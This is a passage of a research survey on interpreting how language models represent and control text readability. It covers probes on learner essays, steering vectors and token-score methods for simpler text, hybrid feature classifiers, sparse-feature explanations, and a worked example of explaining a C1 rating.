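Sentence length matters less in some collections. *Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports* (2026), which covers company reports on environmental and social matters, found that length alone predicted readability poorly. One of its examples is a short, simple sentence that readers can understand only with the preceding text, which was available to the human raters but not to the models.

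Nobody seems to have held length fixed while testing which concepts a CEFR classifier uses, but the existing data would allow it. Naous and colleagues note that sentences of 12 to 17 tokens can fall anywhere on the six-level scale. Kim and colleagues describe a version of their method that contrasts two chosen sets, rather than a concept set and a random one. Researchers could compare noun-rich sentences with noun-poor ones of the same length, and measure the derivatives only on test sentences in that range. If moving towards the noun-rich set still raised the predicted level, the encoder would be using nouns or something that accompanies them. If the effect disappeared, the "many nouns" concept would have been capturing sentence length.

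The results might not carry over to large generative models. Wong and Tanner studied small encoders trained specifically to predict CEFR levels, and took every vector from the marker at the start of the input. In a decoder such as Llama, that position can't draw on any later token, so its hidden state is the same for every text. Researchers would have to find the directions again at the last token or in an average over tokens, and the model may never have learned to predict reading levels.

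## Whether one complexity direction works across texts and can control writing

A classifier can predict reading levels well on texts like those it was trained on without having learned anything that applies to other texts. A single direction for text complexity would have to pass two harder tests. It should predict the level of texts from sources not used to find it, and moving a model's hidden states along it should make the model write simpler or harder text. A direction might pass only the first test, ranking texts from any source correctly but having no effect on the model's writing. Or it might pass only the second, making the model write short sentences but predicting the difficulty of a contract poorly.

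### Probes on unfamiliar collections

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, ran the first kind of test on 6,049 learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages. The essays have CEFR levels, with C1 and C2 merged. The researchers trained five kinds of probe, some linear and some not, on every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a whole text into one vector.

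In the easier test, they mixed all the collections and held back 20% of the essays for testing. In the harder one, they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each collection. Their baseline used only each essay's length, average sentence length and average word length. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), averaged over all models, probes and layers.

| | Familiar collections | Unseen collection | Relative drop |
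|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 | 35% |
| Three-number baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 | 25% |
| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 | 70% |

The paper's text reports the first drop as 37.9%, but its averages give 35%. On unseen collections, the probes' advantage over three simple measurements shrank by more than two thirds.

One likely reason is that a probe can predict an essay's level by recognising which collection it comes from. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections 76% are at B2 or above. A probe whose training data included Italian essays could therefore predict their level fairly well just by recognising the language. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of the collections, such as topic, language, task type and rating method, instead of a general dimension of proficiency.

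The failure was only partial for some probes. Those on E5-Large, an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.420 on unseen collections. The best of them, a plain linear regression, averaged 0.446 across layers, 0.110 above the baseline. Its score fell by 24%, about as much as the baseline's. This was the best of 35 combinations of model and probe, so luck may account for some of its lead. Size did not help, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.352 and the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 0.384.

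QWK may also understate how well the probes transfer, because it penalizes a probe that ranks essays correctly but places them at the wrong level. Suppose an unseen collection has three B1 essays and three B2 essays, and a probe places every essay exactly one level too high. Its ranking is perfect, but its QWK is only 0.33. Such shifts are plausible because some collections based their levels on exam results, one on the level of the writer's course, and another on crowdsourced comparisons between essays. A rank correlation within each collection would show whether the probes ordered the essays correctly despite such shifts.

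For five of the seven languages, the harder test measures transfer to a new language as well as a new collection, because each has only one collection and leaving it out removes the language from training. In the last layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of the nonlinear probes scored lowest on Estonian and Arabic, the only two languages outside the Indo-European family. A probe that failed on Estonian might have worked on new Estonian essays if its training had included other Estonian essays.

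Results from essay scoring fit this explanation. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite a 2026 study by Jinwei Chi and colleagues that trained probes on the outputs of attention heads to predict the quality of school essays. The probes reached a QWK of about 0.67 on essays answering a question not used in training. But all the essays came from similar groups of American students, so the topic changed while the language and the kind of writer stayed much the same.

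### What proficiency probes imply for readability

The labels in the nine collections measure the writers' proficiency, not how hard the essays are to read, so a readability probe might not transfer as poorly as the proficiency probes did.

It does give a reason to distrust readability probes that have been tested only on familiar sources. In a readability dataset, most of the easy texts might come from children's stories and most of the hard ones from contracts. A probe could then score well by detecting the genre, just as a proficiency probe can score well by detecting Italian. There is some evidence that a complexity direction transfers, because the vector made from seven pairs of phrases also worked on Wikipedia sentences, though perhaps partly by tracking their length.

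### Steering towards simpler or harder text

A model that writes for language learners has to control how difficult its text is, and prompting often fails to achieve this. *Right at My Level* (2026) asked language models to rewrite Wikipedia texts using only words at or below a given level. For A1 English, the average score was 42.6%, compared with 20.2% for the original texts, and results were generally worse in other languages. Models that start at the requested level can also drift from it during a long conversation.

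Steering intervenes in the hidden states instead. The usual method collects pairs of texts that differ in the desired property and records the hidden state at the last token of each. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference,

*s* = (1 / *N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> − *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)

where *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> comes from the simple text in pair *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> from the complex one, and *N* is the number of pairs. While the model writes, the researcher adds λ*s* to the hidden states at that layer. A positive λ should make the text simpler and a negative one should make it more complex.

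Here is an example with two units and two pairs:

| Pair | Simple text | Complex text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |

The steering vector is (1, 0), so with λ = 2 a hidden state of (1, 4) becomes (3, 4).

A self-published, exploratory experiment on Qwen3 4B applied this method to 23 pairs of articles from Simple English Wikipedia and ordinary Wikipedia. Over a middle range of steering strengths, a linear fit to steering strength explained 90% of the variation in the Flesch–Kincaid grade of the model's answers (*R*² = 0.896). But the experimenter had used Flesch–Kincaid grades to choose the articles, so the vector may have controlled only sentence and word length. This result also comes from answers to a single question about quantum mechanics, and the same procedure found no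 significant relationship in Llama 3.2 3B.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, ran a much stronger test. They steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They built the readability vector from 100 pairs of summaries written by Claude 3 Sonnet, with each pair containing a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same invented article. They scored the steered summaries with two models trained to judge readability, so the scoring method was separate from the one used to choose the training texts. Steering changed readability in the intended direction on all three kinds of text.

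They also compared steering to prompting the model to use simple or sophisticated language. The table gives average scores for Llama 1B on news articles, where higher scores mean more complex text.

| Method | Towards complex | No change | Towards simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 6.69 | 6.00 | 5.40 |

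A prompt and moderate steering simplified summaries about equally well, but the prompt was better at making them more complex. Doubling the steering strength made the "complex" summaries only slightly more complex and made the "simple" ones more complex again. The scores of the "simple" summaries also varied about twice as much as without steering, perhaps because some had begun to break down. At strengths above 2, models repeated themselves and invented facts, though invention was less of a problem when steering readability than when steering sentiment.

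Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded better to steering and kept their quality longer, but that prompting improved even more with size. Combining steering and prompting gave the strongest control. In one pair of examples from Llama 3.2 3B, the United States was "precipitating a global economic calamity" in the complex version and "close to causing a big economic problem" in the simple one.

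The vector came from invented articles but also worked on real ones, so it generalizes to some extent. It is less clear what the vector represents. The simple summaries in the training pairs had both easier words and shorter sentences, so the vector mixes at least two aspects of complexity. The trained scorers may depend heavily on length, as other readability classifiers seem to, and the study did not measure how well people understood the summaries.

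### Changing word probabilities instead

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWAI, a method that controls the reading level of a model's writing by changing the scores of possible next tokens rather than the model's hidden states. SWAI first gives high marks to tokens that are clearly more common in texts at the target level than in texts at other levels. Then, at each step of writing, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the scores of the 50 with the highest marks.

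Adding 1.5 to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to an unfavoured token by about 4.5. Suppose a model gives *assist* a probability of 60%, *help* 30% and all other words together 10%. If *help* is the only favoured word, its probability rises to 66% and the probability of *assist* falls to 29%.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles to target an elementary, intermediate or advanced level, and GPT-4o judged which level each result matched. With SWAI, 84.5% of the texts matched the intended level, compared with 37.1% with prompting and 33% expected from guessing. Three people who judged a small sample agreed with the intended level 71% of the time.

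The lead over prompting is probably exaggerated, because the model had no instruction tuning and such models follow instructions poorly. SWAI's own controls are a better comparison. When the researchers shuffled the marks among tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 percentage points, depending on the level. When they aimed for elementary texts but used the marks for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. SWAI's accuracy therefore depends mostly on the information about which tokens belong to each level.

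This result weakens the case that successful steering reveals a general complexity direction. SWAI uses only a list of tokens, with no representation of a text's overall difficulty. It can probably affect sentence length too, because full stops are more frequent in texts with short sentences. If a list of tokens can change a text's reading level, a steering vector might also work mainly by making some tokens more likely. One test would be to steer a model with the vector while keeping its vocabulary fixed, and measure whether the sentence structure still became simpler.

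### When steering vectors fail

Steering vectors work well for some properties and hardly at all for others. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training pairs gave similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction.

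The two differences in the example agree poorly. The first, (2, −1), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the steering vector (1, 0), but the second, (0, 1), has a similarity of 0. Pairs of texts that differ in complexity could also agree poorly if some differed mainly in vocabulary and others mainly in sentence structure. The average difference would then fit neither kind of pair well.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a number that would predict success in advance. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

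SNR = |*s*|² / (*v*<sup>+</sup> + *v*<sup>−</sup>)

where *v*<sup>+</sup> is the total variance of the hidden states for the positive examples, summed over all units, and *v*<sup>−</sup> is the same for the negative ones. In the example with two pairs, the squared length of *s* is 1 and each variance is 0.5, so the ratio is 1. If the average difference doubled and the variances stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.

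Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly a model responded to steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. Vectors may therefore fail because the training examples do not reveal the right direction, even if one exists. But all the real datasets consisted of multiple-choice questions, so a high ratio for a readability vector would be encouraging but would not guarantee fluent text at the right level.

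Steering also depends on when researchers record the hidden states. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models on four types of task and changed only the source of the steering vectors. The strongest vectors came from states in which a model was about to produce the desired behaviour, and the presence of that behaviour in the source text did not explain their success. For readability, this suggests recording the states just before a model writes a simple summary, rather than at the end of a simple text it has processed. A direction found from finished texts might therefore be weak for controlling readability even if it predicts readability well.

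The residual stream may also be a poor place to intervene. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, instead changed the query vectors that attention heads use to select information from other tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on the queries and moved the resulting features towards the average for the desired type of text. In their tests, steering the residual stream disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as steering the queries did. Among other tasks, they used the method to control the level of thinking that educational feedback called for.

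### Levels of thinking

The levels in that experiment come from Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. These are graded like reading levels, but a task's level doesn't depend on how hard its words are. For example, "Write a poem about your dog" is a create task in very easy words.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained linear probes on four models to predict which of six levels of cognitive complexity a question belonged to, using 1,128 questions, 188 at each level. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They first did so at layer 2 in Qwen3 4B, layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 in Gemma 3 4B. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, but they also confused *apply* with *create*,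 perhaps because both kinds of question are often phrased as commands.

A TF-IDF baseline, which ignores word order, reached 73%. Words such as *define*, *compare* and *design* reveal much of the answer. The 17-point lead over this baseline is good evidence that the hidden states encode more than which words appear, but some of the lead could come from word order or familiar phrases. The researchers also mixed questions from two collections before splitting them into training and test sets. This test is therefore comparable to the easier of the two tests on learners' essays, and the 90% score could fall on questions from a new source.

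Raimondi and Gabbrielli also steered one model towards the *create* level by adding the average hidden state at that level minus the average at the question's own level. This raised the level predicted by a probe by about 1 to 1.5 steps. That is roughly the result to expect from the arithmetic, because the added vector moves hidden states towards the examples that the probe was trained to classify as *create*. The rise does not show that the model's answers required more creative thought.

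The researchers acknowledge this and include some sample outputs. Moderate steering at early layers sometimes turned a list of questions into one about interpretation. Steering at later layers, or more strongly, made the model repeat words. The researchers had no reliable way to score the Bloom level of generated text, so the samples are only anecdotal evidence.

### The difficulty of problems

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems, another property that varies by degree. For problems from American competitions, with difficulty estimated from people's results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those estimates. For school-level word problems, with difficulty estimated from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

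Lugoloobi and Russell interpret the gap as a sign that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the two sets contain different problems as well as different labels. If the school problems are all fairly easy, their order will be harder to predict with either kind of label. Giving the same problems both kinds of label would show whether the labels explain the gap.

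They then used the weights of a probe to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Pushing it towards "easy" shortened its answers and raised its accuracy on a set of 500 problems. In their main example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, while the steered model wrote code and reached the right answer. These changes may have little to do with difficulty, since a push that only stopped the repetition would produce the same improvement.

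A November 2026 result from Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, points the other way. They defined difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B wrote while solving a problem. They trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict this number from a model's hidden states on the problem, before it wrote anything. Averaged over layers, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with the true values in four models.

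Probes could decode problem difficulty at every layer, but they needed roughly 20 to 50 directions per layer to do it well. Simple surface features of the problems accounted for about half of the variation in predicted difficulty. Text complexity could well be similar, since it also depends on many features, some easy to count.

Ishraq and colleagues registered their plan for the second test in advance. On 60 problems, they pushed Qwen's hidden states at layer 15 by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The probe's predictions from later layers moved by about 0.19 in each direction, which corresponds to a change of roughly 20% in predicted length if the logarithms are natural. The model's actual reasoning did not become longer or shorter.

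The intervention would have looked successful if the researchers had checked it only with their probe, as in the main measurement for Bloom levels. They tested only one layer, one direction, one strength and one model, so a stronger intervention, or one along several directions at once, might still work. They also note that another group changed the length of a model's reasoning using a direction for length.

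The choice of vector may explain part of the failure. The difficulty vector came from a probe's weights, and moving along those weights does not necessarily change the property the probe predicts. The readability vector that worked on summaries was an average difference between texts. The direction that best predicts reading levels may therefore differ from the one that changes what the model writes.

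## From accurate readability prediction to explanation

A level such as C1 is enough for someone who only wants to sort texts. A teacher adapting a text, an editor revising it or an auditor checking the model also needs to know where the level came from. A useful explanation of a readability score would meet three requirements:

1. It identifies the properties of this particular text that raised the score.
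2. Changing those properties lowers the score.
3. It is true of the model that produced the score, and not just plausible for texts of that kind.

An explanation can meet all three and still be wrong about why people find the text hard, because the model may rely on something that accompanies difficulty without causing it. In the Newsela collection, editors rewrote news articles for different school grades, and average sentence length has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the grade. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) points out that shortening sentences was one of the editors' main changes. In OneStopEnglish, where editors also rewrote each article at several levels, the correlation is only 0.60. A classifier that used only sentence length would be easy to explain, but the explanation would mostly describe how Newsela's editors worked.

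The two kinds of explanation therefore need different tests. Researchers can check an explanation of the prediction by editing the text and running the model again. To check an explanation of the difficulty, they have to give the original and edited texts to readers and measure how well the readers understand each version or how much effort it takes.

### How well current models predict readability

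Thieffry and Martinc tested five open-weight language models with 9 to 30 billion parameters on three English collections and one of Slovenian school textbooks. The models had no training on the task and worked from a prompt that defined each level. Turning on built-in reasoning raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by an average of 0.19 in the two models that they could test with and without it. Asking models without such a mode to write an analysis first did not help (−0.03). Including one example text per level in the prompt raised the average rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.65. More examples didn't improve the ranking further but did help models choose the exact level.

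The best combination was Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning and one example per level. The table compares it with the best readability formula and the best of three neural models trained on each collection.

| Collection | Levels | Rank correlation, formula | Rank correlation, Qwen3.5 | QWK, Qwen3.5 | QWK, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela | 11 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| OneStopEnglish | 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
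| WeeBit | 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Slovenian textbooks | 13 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Qwen3.5 did better than the formulas on WeeBit and far better on the Slovenian textbooks, but worse on the two collections of rewritten articles. The trained models did much better on every collection, partly because they had learned how each one assigns its levels. Larger language models might narrow the gap.

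A reasoning model also writes out reasons, which a teacher could read as an explanation. Thieffry and Martinc evaluated only the levels, so their study doesn't show whether the written reasons determined them. The levels were also unstable, and a reason for a level is of little use if the level changes between runs. When they ran the best combination twice on the same 567 texts, using different hardware and context lengths, 23% of the levels changed, even though they had turned off random sampling. They think tiny numerical differences grew over hundreds of generated tokens, but they can't rule out a difference in the prompt.

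### Using a model that people can read

The most direct way to explain a readability score is to use a simple model, such as a linear classifier, where we can see exactly how much each linguistic feature contributed to it.

The loss in accuracy varies. *Pushing on Text Readability Assessment* (Lee, Jang and Lee, 2021) compared classifiers based on 255 handcrafted features with four fine-tuned transformers and with hybrids of the two. The table gives the best accuracy of each kind, in per cent.

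| Collection | Texts | Handcrafted features | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeeBit | 3,125 | 67.9 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| OneStopEnglish | 567 | 77.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Cambridge exam texts | 300 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 76.3 |

The handcrafted classifier scores 22 percentage points lower than the transformers on WeeBit but no lower on the Cambridge texts, where the transformers had little training data. Wong and Tanner found that a handcrafted classifier scored lower in all five languages they studied.

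However, handcrafted features don't guarantee a readable explanation. The best classifier using handcrafted features on the Cambridge texts was a large set of decision trees, which is much harder to follow than a weighted sum. An editor also wouldn't know what to change in a text that scored too high on some features, such as Lee and colleagues' "semantic noise", which measures the shape of a text's distribution over automatically discovered topics.

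### Adding handcrafted features to a neural model

In Lee and colleagues' hybrid models, a transformer estimates the probability of each readability level. A simpler classifier then receives those probabilities together with the handcrafted features. If the features improve accuracy, they must supply information that the transformer's predictions lack.

Researchers have reported conflicting results. In 2020, Tovly Deutsch and colleagues found no benefit from a similar design that passed on only the transformer's predicted level. Lee and colleagues note that Deutsch's BERT processed only the first 128 tokens of each text, although most WeeBit texts are longer. This limit could explain why that BERT was less accurate, but not why the features didn't help, since they should add more when the model processes only the start of a text.

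The gains Lee and colleagues found varied by collection. Adding features to RoBERTa raised its accuracy by 0.2 points on WeeBit, 2.5 on OneStopEnglish and 8.3 on the Cambridge texts. They tried 224 combinations of models and feature sets and reported the best for each transformer, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. When they trained on samples of WeeBit, the hybrid's lead over BERT shrank as the sample grew.

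Imperial (2021), in *BERT Embeddings for Automatic Readability Assessment*, combined handcrafted features with BERT's sentence embeddings without fine-tuning BERT. The combination outperformed either one alone in eight of nine comparisons on English and Filipino texts. Imperial also removed the syntax and word-variety features, found no significant difference, and concluded that BERT embeddings can fully replace them. The evidence is weak because the test compared only a handful of scores, and the best score on the Filipino texts fell from 0.571 to 0.507 without those features.

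Hybrids can also help with single sentences. *Hybrid Models for Sentence Readability Assessment* (Liu and Lee, 2023) tested them on 650 newspaper sentences from the collection that Sarti and colleagues also studied. The best transformer classified 67.9% of the sentences correctly, and the best hybrid 72.9%. On a larger set of sentences from OneStopEnglish, the gain was only one point.

The most useful result for practice may be that features helped with texts from a new source. Lim, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Hybrid Models in Cross-domain Readability Assessment*, trained models on textbooks from mainland China and tested them on textbooks from Hong Kong. The best transformer's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 23.9%, while the hybrid's fell only from 35.3% to 30.9%. They suggest that the transformer had learned accidental properties of the mainland books. The Hong Kong books also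 use traditional instead of simplified characters, which may have hurt the transformer more than it hurt the feature counts.

These studies suggest that handcrafted features help most when the neural model has few training texts, has not been fine-tuned or is applied to texts from an unfamiliar source. *Learning Syntactic Dense Embedding with Correlation Graph for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fits this pattern, as it reports an improvement over a BERT model that was not fine-tuned. With enough training data, a transformer seems to learn most of what the features measure.

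A hybrid model explains its scores less well than its list of features suggests. If the transformer's probabilities account for most of the final score, the features explain only the rest. An editor would then learn that the hybrid rated a text C1 mainly because the transformer did.

### Predicting from named sparse features

A classifier could instead use features that researchers find inside a neural model and then name. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a different task, detecting text written by AI:

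1. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written texts from human ones.
2. They adapted existing sparse autoencoders to its hidden states at four layers.
3. A language model wrote a short description of each sparse feature from texts that activated it to different degrees.
4. The language model then used only the description to predict how strongly the feature responded to 50 other texts. Dugan and colleagues kept features whose predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7.
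5. They trained a linear classifier on the highest activation of each remaining feature in each text.

They also built a version from the original Gemma, without fine-tuning it to detect AI text. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, where guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | New texts (COLING) | New texts (RAID) |
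|---|---|---|---|
| About 930 handcrafted features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Named features of fine-tuned Gemma | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Named features of original Gemma | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

A classifier using only named features scored one to three points below the fine-tuned detector, a much smaller drop than from switching to handcrafted features. The version based on the original Gemma did best on new texts, but its explanations apply to this new classifier, not to the fine-tuned detector. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary probe on the original Gemma's hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for sparse features over such probes, so the better results on new texts may come from Gemma and not from the sparse features.

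Dugan and colleagues then tested the explanations by asking a language model to rewrite each text without one named feature, and comparing the change in the score with the feature's calculated contribution. In academic peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81. In a broader collection it was only 0.36 to 0.62, and removing 19% to 40% of the named features changed the score in the wrong direction. The rewrites also altered features they were meant to leave alone, which probably accounts for some of the mismatch.

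The names were still useful for auditing. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. An auditor who decides that a detector shouldn't rely on this pattern can delete the feature.

A readability classifier of this kind would need to average each feature's activation over tokens, instead of taking the highest, and use text length as a separate input. The highest activation shows that a feature occurred but not how often, which also affects difficulty. The highest of 500 values also tends to exceed the highest of 20, so every feature would partly reflect text length. These changes would reduce both problems. The classifier would also have to treat difficulty levels as ordered, and researchers would have to test it on sources absent from its training data.

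Syntax would be harder to handle. The strongest features in the AI-text detector often responded to one or two particular words or symbols. Such features could identify *exacerbate* as a hard word but miss the difficulty of "The horse raced past the barn fell", where every word is easy.

### What a mechanistic explanation requires

Researchers can also keep the existing model and trace how it arrives at a readability level. People often call such work "mechanistic", but *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word. Two are cultural, covering either any work by a particular research community or all interpretability research, and neither helps in judging an explanation. The broad technical sense includes any description of a model's internals, such as a probe's accuracy at each layer. The narrow technical sense requires evidence that internal representations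 cause the output. Some researchers go further and require a complete causal path from input to output.

The four approaches to explaining readability scores differ both in what they explain and in how far they meet these definitions:

| Approach | What it explains | Mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features | The simple classifier, exactly | Does not apply, as there is no neural network |
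| Hybrid | The final classifier only | No, because the neural part stays unexplained |
| Named sparse features | The new classifier, if the names are accurate | In the broad sense, with causes known only for the last step |
| Interventions on hidden states | The existing model | In the narrow sense, or the strictest if the whole path is known |

Rewriting a text and checking the score gives good evidence that an explanation is useful, but it doesn't meet the narrow definition by itself because it tests only inputs and outputs. Wong and Tanner's concept vectors come closer because they estimate how the predicted level would change after a small change in the hidden state, but they don't show which parts of the model produce that response.

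Any name given to a neuron, direction or sparse feature may fit only the texts that researchers used to choose it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in 2021, after finding that a neuron or direction in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Dugan and colleagues describe how this problem could affect their own method. If a feature responds to *Tom* only after *Hello*, and the texts contain *Tom* only in that position, the description will probably just mention *Tom* and still pass the test. In an informal check, about half of their descriptions matched the features almost perfectly, while the others were too broad to varying degrees. Testing each name on other collections, and on near misses such as *Tom* without *Hello*, would expose many of these errors.

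A second difficulty is that even the centroids of Acevedo and colleagues left most of each sentence vector unexplained. An explanation of a readability score has to cover most of what determines the prediction, but not the whole vector, because much of the vector may have no effect on the predicted level. Researchers can test whether an explanation does so by keeping only the parts of the vector included in the explanation, setting the rest to average values and measuring how often the predicted level stays the same.

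Finally, finding where a model holds some information does not explain how the model computed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate this with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". A complete explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the pattern. Similarly, a direction for rare words might explain why a model predicts C1, but not how it identified *exacerbate* as rare. A teacher can do without the second explanation, since people usually want only the most immediate causes of an outcome. An auditor may need it, because a model that estimates rarity from spelling could fail on names or borrowed words.

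### One sentence and four explanations

Suppose a model rates this sentence C1: "The committee's reluctance to endorse the proposal stemmed from concerns that its implementation would exacerbate existing disparities." Three edits help to test why:

- **Easier words:** "The committee's reluctance to support the plan came from fears that its introduction would worsen existing gaps."
- **Fewer nouns:** "The committee hesitated to endorse the proposal because it feared that implementing it would exacerbate existing disparities."
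- **Padding:** "As we all know and as you can now see," followed by the original sentence.

Take a linear classifier with invented weights, where 4 stands for B2, 5 stands for C1 and the nearest whole number gives the level:

score = 0.4 + 0.5 × (letters per word) + 0.2 × (number of nouns)

| Version | Words | Letters per word | Nouns | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 6.88 | 6 | 5.0 | C1 |
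| Easier words | 17 | 5.53 | 6 | 4.4 | B2 |
| Fewer nouns | 17 | 6.35 | 3 | 4.2 | B2 |
| Padding | 27 | 5.37 | 6 | 4.3 | B2 |

Word length contributes 3.4 points to the original score and nouns contribute 1.2. These figures describe the classifier exactly, and the edits confirm them. But adding short words to an otherwise unchanged sentence also lowers its predicted level, so an editor who followed the explanation literally could make the text longer without making it easier to read.

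In a hybrid model, most of the C1 rating might come from the transformer and a little from word length. The edits would show which of these two inputs changed, but if the transformer's C1 probability fell after the second edit, the editor still wouldn't know whether the change in the nouns or the slightly shorter words had caused the drop.

A classifier on sparse features might list "abstract nouns formed from verbs", active on *implementation*, and "formal verbs", active on *exacerbate*. An edit that removes *implementation* but keeps *exacerbate* should switch off the noun feature, leave the verb feature on and lower the difficulty score by the noun feature's contribution. The noun feature's name should also be tested on easy text. If the feature stays off for *payment* in "The payment was late", it may respond to long words or formal writing instead.

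Researchers could trace the cause inside an existing encoder by running it on the original sentence but replacing one component of the hidden state with its value from the version with easier words. This component could be the state's position along a direction for rare words. Suppose the probability of C1 is 70% for the original, 30% for the easier version and 34% for the original with the replaced component. The replacement then lowers the probability by 36 points, which is 90% of the 40-point drop from using easier words. If replacing random components of the same size has little effect, this is good evidence that the encoder uses that direction for this sentence.

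Even then, the edit might not help readers. If B2 learners understood the version with easier words no better than the original, the encoder would be responding to vocabulary when their main problem was something else. They might be struggling with the chain of nouns or not know why a committee would worry about disparities.
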